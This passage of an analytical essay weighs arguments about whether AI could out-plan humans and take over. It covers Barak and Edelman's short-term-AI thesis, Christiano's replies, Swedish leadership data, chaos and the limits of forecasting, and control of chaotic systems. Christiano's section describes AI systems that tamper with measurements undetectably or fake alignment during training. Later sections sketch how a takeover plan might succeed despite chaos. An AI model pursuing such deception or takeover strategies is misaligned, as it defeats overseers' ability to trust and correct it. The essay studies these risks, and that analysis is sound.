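Claim 3 concerns AI systems that improve themselves. Scaling laws are observed relationships between a system's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a given amount of hardware can achieve only so much, an AI cannot improve without limit by rewriting its own code. Christiano accepted that limits exist but thought they were too far away to matter much. He estimated that doubling research effort lets developers reach the same performance with a quarter of the computing power, and he called this conservative. If the researchers are AI programs, the same chips can then run four times as many of them, which is more than enough for the next doubling. This growth speeds up until new ideas become much harder to find. Edelman replied that, in the studies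 he had seen, better designs shifted the scaling curve by a constant factor and hardly changed its slope. Christiano said this was consistent with his view, so the two differed mainly over how long the efficiency gains would continue.

Claim 4 is that reinforcement learning gets exponentially harder as the reward becomes more distant, because a single dead end along the way can eliminate the reward. Barak and Edelman conclude, in Claim 5, that developers will build powerful systems by training them on short-term objectives. Their standard example is a language model, which learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. People may later use the model on long projects, but most of what it knows comes from training. To compare training with learning on the job, Barak and Edelman consider a worker who reads about ten pages a day, or roughly 2 million tokens a year, and assume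 that future AIs will train on about a trillion tokens. They wrote that the worker would need 5 million years to read as much, although their own figures give 500,000. Either figure supports their point that a year on the job adds very little to such a system's experience.

In Claim 6, Barak and Edelman argue that a long-term goal will consistently emerge from short-term training only if it is correlated with the training objective or causally related to it. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a poor mark for it, and get easy marks from then on. They say it would not do this, because its training rewarded each task separately and never the total over many tasks.

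They find the same pattern in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a text that just repeats the word "blah", the first few repetitions are surprising and would score badly, but after ten or so the next "blah" is almost certain. A system that maximized its total score over a long text would write "blah" forever, because the later gains would outweigh the early losses. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training scored one token at a time, on text that people had written.

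The examples show that short-term training does not have to produce long-term goals, but not that such goals will be rare. Barak and Edelman admit in a footnote that someone might produce them by accident. They expected avoiding this to be easier than giving good goals to an AI meant to care about the distant future.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

To show what a superhuman strategy would look like in practice, Barak and Edelman describe two ways of using AI to run a company. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and suggests what to do, and people decide. The adviser must explain how its suggestion would improve a measure they understand. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The managers can argue about whether market share is worth the money, and some months later they can see whether they gained any.

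An AI chief executive chooses the best strategy for the long run, even if that strategy makes no measurable progress along the way and there is no short explanation of why it is good. The company benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end, so its owners have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess engine that gives up its queen. The sacrifice may be right because the engine has an answer to every possible reply for many moves ahead, in which case the only justification is an enormous game tree.

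Barak and Edelman think AI will be most useful as an engineer, plausibly useful as an adviser and least useful as a chief executive. They argue that plans with many branching moves and countermoves are much less useful in a world where events the plan didn't anticipate keep happening. They also doubt that a sensible board would follow any AI blindly, given how often people disagree about whether a human chief executive has done well. Barak added in the LessWrong discussion that a company may sacrifice profit for growth, but it still has to make measurable progress on something.

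Blind trust may be more likely than they suppose. Chess players follow engines whose reasons they cannot see, because the engines have a long record of being right. A board might trust an AI chief executive in the same way if AI-run companies kept outperforming the others. But that record would take years to build, because a company's decisions can take years to judge, whereas a chess engine can play thousands of games in a few days.

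Barak and Edelman also considered a different kind of AI chief executive, whose superhuman intuition nobody can explain but leads to good results in the long run. They could not rule this out, but saw no evidence for it in the deep learning of their day. They added that the "gut feeling" of great chief executives is often about which measure matters most, such as growth over profit, and less often about a particular decision.

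They also discuss the "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They say that hacking, technological research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, so an AI could excel at them without leading anything. They are sceptical about social manipulation, and remark that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog knows how little intelligence helps. A LessWrong reader replied that people are much better at this than other dogs, since a person can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more. The reader had also attended workshops on persuasion, and said that many people there struggled because the skills require keeping several ideas in mind at once. Even if the returns to intelligence diminish here, they are not negligible.

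These judgments rest on a view of how humans became powerful. Very simple computing machines can do only limited tasks, but any machine past a certain threshold can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold, and that language, printing and the internet then allowed large groups to achieve what no individual could. On this view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not necessarily because he was cleverer. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied that two computers can both be universal in this sense while one is vastly faster, and that AI systems might also combine their efforts better than people, who exchange information slowly and do not fully trust one another. Barak answered that the right comparison was with people who already had short-term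 AI to supply the speed and memory.

### The Swedish army's test scores

Barak and Edelman's only data about leaders come from the Swedish army. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to running a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above the average.

The figures come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Sweden's military records to its registers of jobs and incomes. Nearly all Swedish men used to sit a two-day assessment at 18 or 19. It included a written test of problem solving, technical understanding, and verbal, numerical and spatial ability, which the army converted to a scale from 1 to 9. A psychologist then interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership on the same scale. The table gives average scores for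 men born between 1951 and 1980, with earnings for 2011. Barak and Edelman calculated the distances from the average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Distance from average (standard deviations) | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | +1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | +1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | +0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
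| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | +0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | +0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | +0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | +0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | +0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |

Doctors score about a third of a standard deviation higher than the heads of large firms on a test of cognitive ability, but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs with longer horizons need less of this ability. They accept that firms might do better with cleverer leaders, but think companies that pay their leaders so much are unlikely to keep overlooking better candidates.

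Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay and gave four reasons why the data are weak evidence. Competent chief executives are quite clever, even if they are not at the extreme. Cognitive ability takes many loosely related forms, so the people best at running companies will seldom be the best at a written test. Real-world experience also matters a great deal. And companies do not always choose the best person for the job. He thought that chief executives' high pay and unusual cleverness were, if anything, signs that ability matters.

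Christiano's point about different abilities can be put into numbers. Suppose that boards chose perfectly, and that the heads of large firms came from the most suitable 0.1 percent of men. On a bell curve, that group would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. Its average on any single trait would be 3.4 multiplied by the correlation between that trait and suitability. An average of +0.85 on the cognitive test would then mean a correlation of 0.25, which is modest but far from zero. The Swedish result could therefore occur even if boards never made a mistake.

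The test's scale also has a ceiling, a problem neither side raised. Everyone in the best 4 percent gets the top score of 9, so a man in the top 0.1 percent scores the same as one who barely makes the top 4 percent. The population average is 5.1 and the standard deviation is 1.9, so no occupation could average more than about two standard deviations above the mean, and a result of +3 was impossible. The heads of large firms still score well below the maximum, so most of them are clearly not geniuses at written tests, but the shortfall is smaller than Barak and Edelman's comparison suggests.

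Scores also rise with the size of the job, from 5.8 for the heads of the smallest firms to 6.7 for the heads of the largest, and from 5.5 for unsuccessful council candidates to 6.4 for members of parliament. If demanding long-range decisions depended little on this ability, the rise would have no obvious explanation. Dal Bó and colleagues themselves used the data to argue that Sweden chooses politicians who are markedly more able than the people they represent.

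Other Swedish evidence points to a mixture of traits. Science Norway reported on a separate study in which top executives were in the best 5 percent of the population on a combination of abilities, though Knuepfer, one of the researchers, said they did not belong to any "cognitive elite". The heads of large firms also come top of the table on the leadership score, which was awarded by psychologists looking for perseverance, independence, initiative and tolerance of stress, among other qualities. Barak and Edelman can fairly say that such qualities are not the same as processing information, but nothing suggests that an AI would lack them, since a program does not get tired or lose its nerve.

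Edelman agreed that the passage on chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, and said that good evidence on intelligence and long-range strategy was very hard to find. He added that even if more intelligent leaders did perform better, leaders of ordinary ability might be able to make up the difference with short-term AI.

### Christiano's middle position

Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman on much more than Yudkowsky would. He expected AI to have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and he shared their scepticism about a "galaxy-brained" AI that outwits humanity at three-dimensional chess. He also thought that developers could postpone the danger significantly, though not indefinitely, by deliberately keeping their systems narrow. But he put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent and regarded it as the largest part of the total risk to humanity's survival.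 He accepted that AI would probably not take over the world, but he did not find that very comforting.

Christiano disagreed mainly over Hypothesis 2. Barak and Edelman ask whether people would want AIs with long-term goals because such AIs plan better. Christiano thought people might get them without wanting them, even if the systems were no better than humans at long-range planning, and he described two ways this could happen.

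One way an AI could acquire long-term goals starts with how developers judge its work. A company that wants an AI to write good software can have people read the code and the AI's reasons for it, or it can run the code and see what happens. Running it is usually more informative, so competition pushes companies to judge by results. Training then rewards whatever makes the results look good, which can include interfering with the measurements. When the company discovers a case of interference, it will be tempted to use that case to train the AI not to interfere. The AI may learn that, or it may learn to interfere only in ways the company would never discover. An AI that learns the second lesson is taking account of events far beyond its task, so the company would have trained a system with long-term goals when it only wanted a programmer. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 percent chance that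 this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore the danger Christiano was describing. The AI would need to hide its interference almost perfectly, because even a few visible failures would alarm its owners. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies already spend money to prevent because they suffer the consequences themselves. Another participant thought climate change was a better comparison, since most of the harm would fall on society. Christiano expected companies to notice the problems but treat only the symptoms, because a little more training can quickly remove any particular fault.

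Barak doubted that anyone would build a single AI responsible for everything. He described separate systems that propose a new feature, write the code, test it, release it and measure the results, each with its own objective. The testing system is rewarded for finding faults in the coding system's work, while managers watch simple measures such as how quickly a web page loads. Christiano thought that companies would divide the work this way, but he worried about who would settle disputes between the systems. He compared the managers to people who know nothing about software overseeing the senior engineers building Amazon, when every engineer cares only about looking good that day. He argued that society copes with experts by building up trust over long periods, not because a layperson can judge an argument between two of them.

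Christiano's other route is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a different aim. Training might happen to produce an AI with some long-term aim of its own. If the AI understands its situation, it has a reason to perform well, since poor performance would lead to further training that might change its aim. Almost any long-term aim could therefore lead to good results in training, and watching the AI's behaviour would not reveal which aim it had. Christiano gave a 25 percent chance that this would become a serious problem early enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

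Edelman considered this speculative but plausible. He suggested that developers might be able to discourage long-term goals if the part of a system that represents its goal were separate from the rest. He also expected training to favour systems that pursue the short-term objective directly, because they improve with every example, whereas a system with a hidden aim has to reason its way to good behaviour each time. His most important reply was that deception would have to occur "extremely consistently" for Hypothesis 2 to hold, because a few powerful and honest short-term systems would refute it.

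But a takeover does not require Hypothesis 2 in so strict a form. If many of the AI systems guarding computer networks, factories and laboratories had long-term aims, and nobody could tell which ones, people could not rely on any of them, even if honest systems were possible. Barak and Edelman wanted more research on preventing harm, for example by making computer systems harder to break into, since such work would also protect against malicious people. Christiano agreed that defenders might do well in computer security, but argued that people who relied on AI to restrain other AI would be in trouble if the AI guards shared the aims of the systems they were guarding against. He also accepted that matters would be much better if deception were only occasional, but feared that deceptive systems might perform better and that developers would then choose them.

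Neither side thought the essay had settled the question. Edelman said its argument should lower some people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe without ruling it out. Christiano told Barak he would accept a 75 percent chance that there was no problem, would disagree with 90 percent but find it plausible, and thought 99 percent hard to defend. Barak preferred not to give probabilities for events of this kind and doubted that the difference between 75 and 90 percent meant anything.

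### Whether people can check a move they could not foresee

Barak and Edelman argue in Claim 2 that people will often be able to follow a superhuman plan once someone explains it, because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding it. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but students now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. If people can follow such a plan, their failure to foresee it matters less. Vinge's principle is consistent with this because it limits only what people can predict beforehand.

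Suppose the queen sacrifice wins by force seven moves later. Finding it by brute force means searching all 14 plies, or about 4 × 10²¹ lines. Checking the engine's plan takes less work, because a person needs to consider only one move for the winning side at each turn. But they must still consider every reply, about 35 each time, which leaves about 64 billion lines. That is tens of billions of times fewer than the full search, but still far too many for a person to work through. A computer could check them all, using a program that contains little more than the rules of chess.

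Strong players look for the idea behind a move, and researchers have tested whether an engine's ideas can be taught. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a pattern of activity inside the neural network, and looked for patterns that could account for a sequence of moves as well as a single position. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI that did not know the concept could learn it and use it to solve a task. For each remaining concept, they collected positions in which it mattered, along with AlphaZero's solutions.

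Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an account on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often on the second attempt. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

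In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the side of the board where the kings usually shelter. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. AlphaZero searched a great many positions to find the move, but Schut and colleagues explain it in a sentence and support it with a main line of eight moves and a few alternatives.

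This counts in favour of Barak and Edelman, but it weakens their contrast between the adviser and the chief executive. If people can learn some of a superhuman player's ideas, an AI need not choose between explaining itself and demanding blind trust. The experiment was small, however, and in the published version Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call it preliminary and describe the concepts as being at the frontier of human understanding. Four people improved on their own earlier scores, and some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. All four had held a world title and were among the strongest players alive, and the researchers had kept only concepts that at least one other learner could pick up. The study shows that some of AlphaZero's unforeseen ideas can be taught, but not what share of them, and the grandmasters still could not beat AlphaZero afterwards.

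In mathematics, people can check a proof without understanding it if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can test every step against fixed rules. This works whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and even if no person could have thought of it. The reader still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it seems to mean. Barak and Edelman hoped that short-term AI would extend this method to software, so that people could prove important computer systems secure.

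Kosoy replied that a proof about software is only as reliable as its description of the world. A proof that assumes a chip works perfectly does not stop an attacker who exploits a fault in the chip, and for much realistic software even defining what counts as secure would take enormous effort. She asked how anyone would verify that a defence against a biological attack was foolproof. Barak answered that his argument did not depend on formal proofs, because defenders could also use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities as they do now.

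Checking is most effective for work that Barak and Edelman call short-term. People can check a proof against its statement, run a program's tests, and replay a chess position under the rules. A ten-year strategy for a company or country allows no such check, so the people who approve it have to rely on the reasons they are given. An AI adviser with aims of its own could give them a short, clear reason that was false, and they might not find out for years.

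## Whether an unpredictable world limits a better planner

Barak and Edelman argue that skill at processing information is less useful over longer horizons, because many real systems are chaotic. Whether this protects humanity depends on how far ahead even a perfect forecaster could predict such systems, and on whether a planner can control them without predicting them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, investigated the limits of forecasting in 2023.

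### Tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on that mind also applies to weaker ones, including any AI that people could build. At some tasks, even this mind would do little better than people, either because people already do them almost perfectly or because no mind can do them well.

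A companion page by the same researchers, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), illustrates this with three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while chess left engines plenty of room to improve on human play. In pinball, the ball's path becomes unpredictable after a few bounces, so no one can plan far ahead. An AI might still beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table, but not by calculating where the ball will go.

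Defenders of the chess analogy assume that a struggle for control of the world is like chess, where extra thinking keeps helping. If it is more like pinball, where extra thinking soon stops helping, an AI's advantage would have to come from something other than foresight.

### How fast an error grows

Suppose two starting states of a chaotic system are a tiny distance d0 apart. After time t, the distance between them is roughly

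d(t) = d0 e^(Lt)

L, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the error grows. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size D, such as the width of the thing the forecaster is trying to hit. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

T = (1/L) ln(D/d0)

The prediction horizon depends on the precision of the first measurement only through a logarithm, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time, ln(10)/L. Each improvement is probably harder than the last.

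Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a simplified table with no slope, friction or bumpers, where the ball bounces among three round disks arranged in a triangle. Two copies of the ball travelling side by side, a tiny distance apart, would strike a disk's curved edge at slightly different points and bounce off at slightly different angles, so the gap between them would widen as they crossed to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2s/r, where s is the distance between the disks and r is their radius. With disks 5 cm apart and 2 cm in radius, an error in the ball's predicted position grows at least fivefold per bounce.

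A starting error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. If one copy of the ball then hits the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk. In the formula, L is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce, so measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only 2.30/1.61, or about 1.4 bounces. The table applies the formula to other starting errors.

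| Error at the start | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| The size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |

The last row is there because Heninger overstates the quantum limit. He writes that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. A pinball weighs about 80 grams, and at that mass quantum uncertainty matters only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. In practice, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the forecast long before quantum uncertainty did. Even if it didn't, a starting error ten million times smaller would add only ten bounces, so the mistake does not affect his conclusion that the ceiling is low.

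The table also shows how far prediction could improve before reaching the limit. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces, while a forecaster with atomic precision can follow it for nearly four times as long. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict the eighth bounce when people could not. Whether that would be a decisive advantage depends on what it could do with five extra bounces of warning.

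### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the most studied chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, a detailed simulation predicts it less accurately than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year.

*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, by Fuqing Zhang, Sun and colleagues, tested how much weather forecasts would improve with better measurements. The researchers used the European weather centre's main model, which could make useful forecasts about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier. They ran it ten times from slightly different starting states that reflected the real uncertainty in the measurements, then again with that uncertainty cut to a tenth. Even with the smaller uncertainty, the forecasts had nothing in common by day 15. One run starting on 24 December 2015 missed a cold spell in northern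 Europe and forecast extreme cold across most of the United States, where the weather turned out normal or slightly warm. The researchers concluded that measurements ten times better would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Zhang, who led the study, told his university, Penn State, that the limit was on average "about two weeks".

In the formula, gaining five days from a tenfold improvement in measurement means that errors double every day and a half. If that rate held at every scale, each further tenfold improvement would add another five days, without limit. But errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and they then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement therefore adds less time than the last. If successive improvements added 5 days, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, the total gain could never exceed 10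 days. This is why most meteorologists expect a fixed limit that no measurement could overcome.

Machine learning has reopened the question. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from several decades of past weather. For each of 732 dates and times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the ten-day error by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In a smaller set of more precise calculations, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and still showed some skill at 33 days.

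Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and say that nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. Four days ahead, the adjusted states cut GraphCast's error by 62 percent, but they cut the error of Pangu-Weather, another neural network, by only 21 percent. Some of the adjustments must therefore have corrected GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the weather data.

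Vonich and Hakim (2026) then tried to separate these effects in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They found that adjusting GraphCast itself, with the starting state left alone, improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state. A better forecast is therefore not enough to tell whether the starting data or the model was at fault. They next accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average gains shrank from 64 percent to 10 percent, which suggests that the remaining changes were closer to real corrections of the weather data.

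Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, question whether AI weather models can measure the limit at all. They found that these models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, and they trace this to training data that leave out the small, fast motions through which such errors spread. One version of Pangu-Weather forecasts in 24-hour steps and stays useful for 9.3 days. Another uses one-hour steps, and its errors grow more like those in physics-based models, but it stays useful for only 2 days. Vonich and Hakim could reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, so at large scales the atmosphere must be at least that predictable. The question is open, but even a 30-day limit would rule out forecasting the next year's weather.

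The work of Hassanzadeh and colleagues also shows how a forecaster can improve without better measurements. The models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones and ignore the rest, which slows the growth of errors. An AI might find similar shortcuts in other systems that people have only tried to simulate in detail. This approach also has limits. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that AI models now rival physics-based ones about a month ahead when both give probabilities instead of a single forecast, but can do worse on record-breaking extremes. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year, and some broke down, drifted away from realistic weather or lost the seasonal cycle.

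Heninger and Johnson agree that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict the details. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. In some systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably.

### People as chaotic systems

The human mind may be the unpredictable system that matters most in a takeover. AI Impacts reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors typically growing in less than a second. If the whole brain does the same, an exact copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original almost immediately. An AI that rehearsed a conversation on the copy could not be sure the same words would work on the real person. Heninger and Johnson conclude that people may be harder to manipulate than some accounts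 of superintelligence suppose.

Heninger and Johnson also give reasons for caution. People predict one another's behaviour all the time, so parts of the brain must be non-chaotic or have stable averages. They suggest looking at how well the most skilled human manipulators do, but had not done so themselves. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that many people are already very good at manipulation without being superintelligent. A con artist relies on common human wishes and fears, not a model of the victim's neurons, and changes the story when it isn't working. Chaos would prevent an AI from writing a perfect script in advance, but not from using the con artist's methods.

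### Control without foresight

Chaos has not stopped people from landing on the moon, wiping out smallpox or running airlines through weather they could not forecast a month ahead. People have also become much better at living with hurricanes, which remain chaotic. Zhang and colleagues note that by 2016 the average error in a five-day forecast of an Atlantic storm's track was smaller than the error in a two-day forecast had been in 1990. A defender of the chaos argument would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Heninger and Johnson claim only that some particular abilities have low ceilings, and these successes do not refute that claim.

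Pinball players can play well without predicting the ball's path through the chaotic part of the table. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the chaotic part of the table, and he takes this as support for his view that chaos limits skill. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that Heninger had proved a limit on predicting the ball but none on playing the game. Another reader quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

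Catching the ball works because, under the formula, errors grow exponentially only while nobody intervenes. Each time a player stops the ball, the error returns to its starting size. Suppose a player could see the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would reach 0.5 millimetres before each correction but never exceed that, even after a thousand bounces. The player would have to see accurately and react quickly, but would never have to predict more than one bounce ahead.

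*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a general method for controlling a chaotic system with small adjustments. Such a system keeps passing close to cycles that it could repeat forever, but it never stays on one because the cycles are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The controller picks the most useful cycle and waits until the system happens to come near it. From then on, the controller measures the system each time it comes round and makes a small adjustment that pushes it back towards the cycle. The controller does not need to know the equations behind the system, because it can work out the right adjustments from past measurements.

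Ott and colleagues tested the method on a simple chaotic equation. With a little random noise, the system stayed near the chosen point most of the time but occasionally broke away, and more noise made it break away more often. When the adjustments were very small, the controller had to wait longer for the system to come close enough to the point. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) later showed how to steer a chaotic system quickly to a target, even with noise, by using its sensitivity to small changes.

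Ott and colleagues pointed out that chaos can even help the controller, because a small push can select one of many different behaviours in a chaotic system but changes an orderly system's behaviour only slightly. This would be an advantage for an AI that had little physical power but could measure and calculate very well.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, applied the idea to a classic model of chaos whose path traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings. They used tiny nudges to keep the system on one wing. According to Physics World, this worked at least 80 percent of the time when they forecast far enough ahead. Longer forecasts made the control more effective, so foresight still helps someone who is steering. But the model has only three variables. Nobody has steered real weather this way, and Miyoshi and Sun urged caution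 about trying.

Having to steer continuously is also a weakness in a conflict. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day, because the uncertainty never stops growing. A LessWrong reader made the same point about chaotic systems in general, adding that control ends once the controller loses contact with the system. An AI steering a government or a market would have to keep intervening, which gives people more chances to notice. The same reader argued that opponents who react quickly can cancel a clever intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design, and can make themselves harder to predict by choosing some of their actions at random.

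### What a chess engine does instead of foreseeing the game

A chess engine does not foresee the whole game either. A 14-ply search covers only a small part of a 40-move game, which has 80 plies. The engine plays one move, waits for the reply and searches again from the new position. This is replanning, or choosing a new best action after each observation instead of following a fixed plan.

Suppose the engine guesses each of its opponent's replies correctly 60 percent of the time. The chance that it foresees the next ten replies is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This hardly matters, because it does not have to choose its tenth move until it has seen the first nine replies. Like a spectator who cannot predict the engine's moves, the engine does not know how the game will go. It wins because it chooses better moves than its opponent each time.

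Chaos gives less support to Barak and Edelman's conclusion if a planner can revise its plans. A world that becomes unpredictable after a few months would ruin a ten-year strategy fixed in advance. But a planner that can revise its strategy every week needs only to do somewhat better than its rivals each week, and small gains can add up.

Chess makes replanning unusually easy. The engine sees the exact position after every move, so no errors carry over from one search to the next. It can also judge fairly reliably which positions are worth reaching, even when the end of the game is far beyond its search. A planner in the real world has to spend time finding out what happened, and has no equally reliable way to judge whether it is winning. Money, computing power and allies are only rough measures. An AI with good short-term forecasts but a poor idea of what makes a strong position could replan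 constantly and still make no progress.

### Which plans chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson argue against a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, which ends with someone building tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that "no intelligence in the world" could make the predictions this plan needs, because at some point the chain will meet a chaotic system. That is right, given the mathematics of error growth. But Heninger and Johnson admit in a note that they had not found the story in writing and knew it only from conversation, so it is a poor guide to what defenders of the chess analogy believe.

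Yudkowsky's protein scenario is different, because the AI could check each stage before starting the next. If a delivery of proteins got lost, it could order another. Doubts about this plan concern chemistry and speed and have little to do with chaos.

A long plan is much more likely to succeed if the planner can retry failed steps. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 90 percent of the time, the plan succeeds only 12 percent of the time. With up to three attempts at each step, it succeeds 98 percent of the time, assuming that one failure does not make the next more likely and that nobody becomes suspicious. An AI could retry a rejected purchase order many times, but a failed attempt to seize a power station might end the whole plan. Chaos therefore matters most for plans with a step that the AI must get right the first time.

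Another LessWrong reader argued that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would "come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Such a plan might work in any weather, or finish before errors have time to grow. For example, an attack on thousands of computers at once could be over in hours, and engineers design computers to behave predictably. AI Impacts adds that any intelligent planner has a reason to make the world less chaotic, as people do when they put trains on tracks or plant forests in rows. An AI that controlled many factories could do the same.

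AI Impacts warns against treating every chaotic system as an obstacle. It is often hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic. Even when a system is chaotic, someone may be able to remove the chaos or choose which of its patterns will occur, so only some chaotic systems will be unpredictable in a way that matters.

Heninger and Johnson apply this analysis to Barak and Edelman's essay and agree with only part of it. They accept that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in chaotic systems, but deny that people therefore need less skill to deal with them, because it is difficult to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. Like Christiano, they think that leaders' need for other qualities, such as charisma, could explain the Swedish test scores. They also doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many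 things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. They think Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but does not show that it is close to zero.

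## Whether AI can forecast better than the best humans

Chaos limits prediction, but it does not show how close people already are to that limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that in many fields they are very close. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it as they do of other tools. Part of their case is that few real tasks resemble chess.

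In his slides accompanying the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability. Chess has a computational limit, because people cannot examine enough positions and a faster machine can. Writing has an intrinsic limit, because the task itself leaves no room to do it vastly better than a good human writer. Medical research has a knowledge limit, because nobody can find out whether a drug works just by thinking about it. More computing power removes only the computational limit.

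Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are already near the limit in two tasks, forecasting and persuasion. They attributed this to irreducible error, which remains for any predictor because the outcome is partly random or unknowable. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. Both predictions matter to whether an AI could take over, because one that could foresee politics and talk people into helping it would need few other resources to gain power.

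*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), one of many replies to *AI as Normal Technology*, cites protein folding, where human methods stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. People had been near a human limit, which can easily be mistaken for an irreducible one. But a protein folds into much the same shape every time, so there was always an answer to find, whereas an election may have no settled answer until people vote.

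### Scoring a forecast

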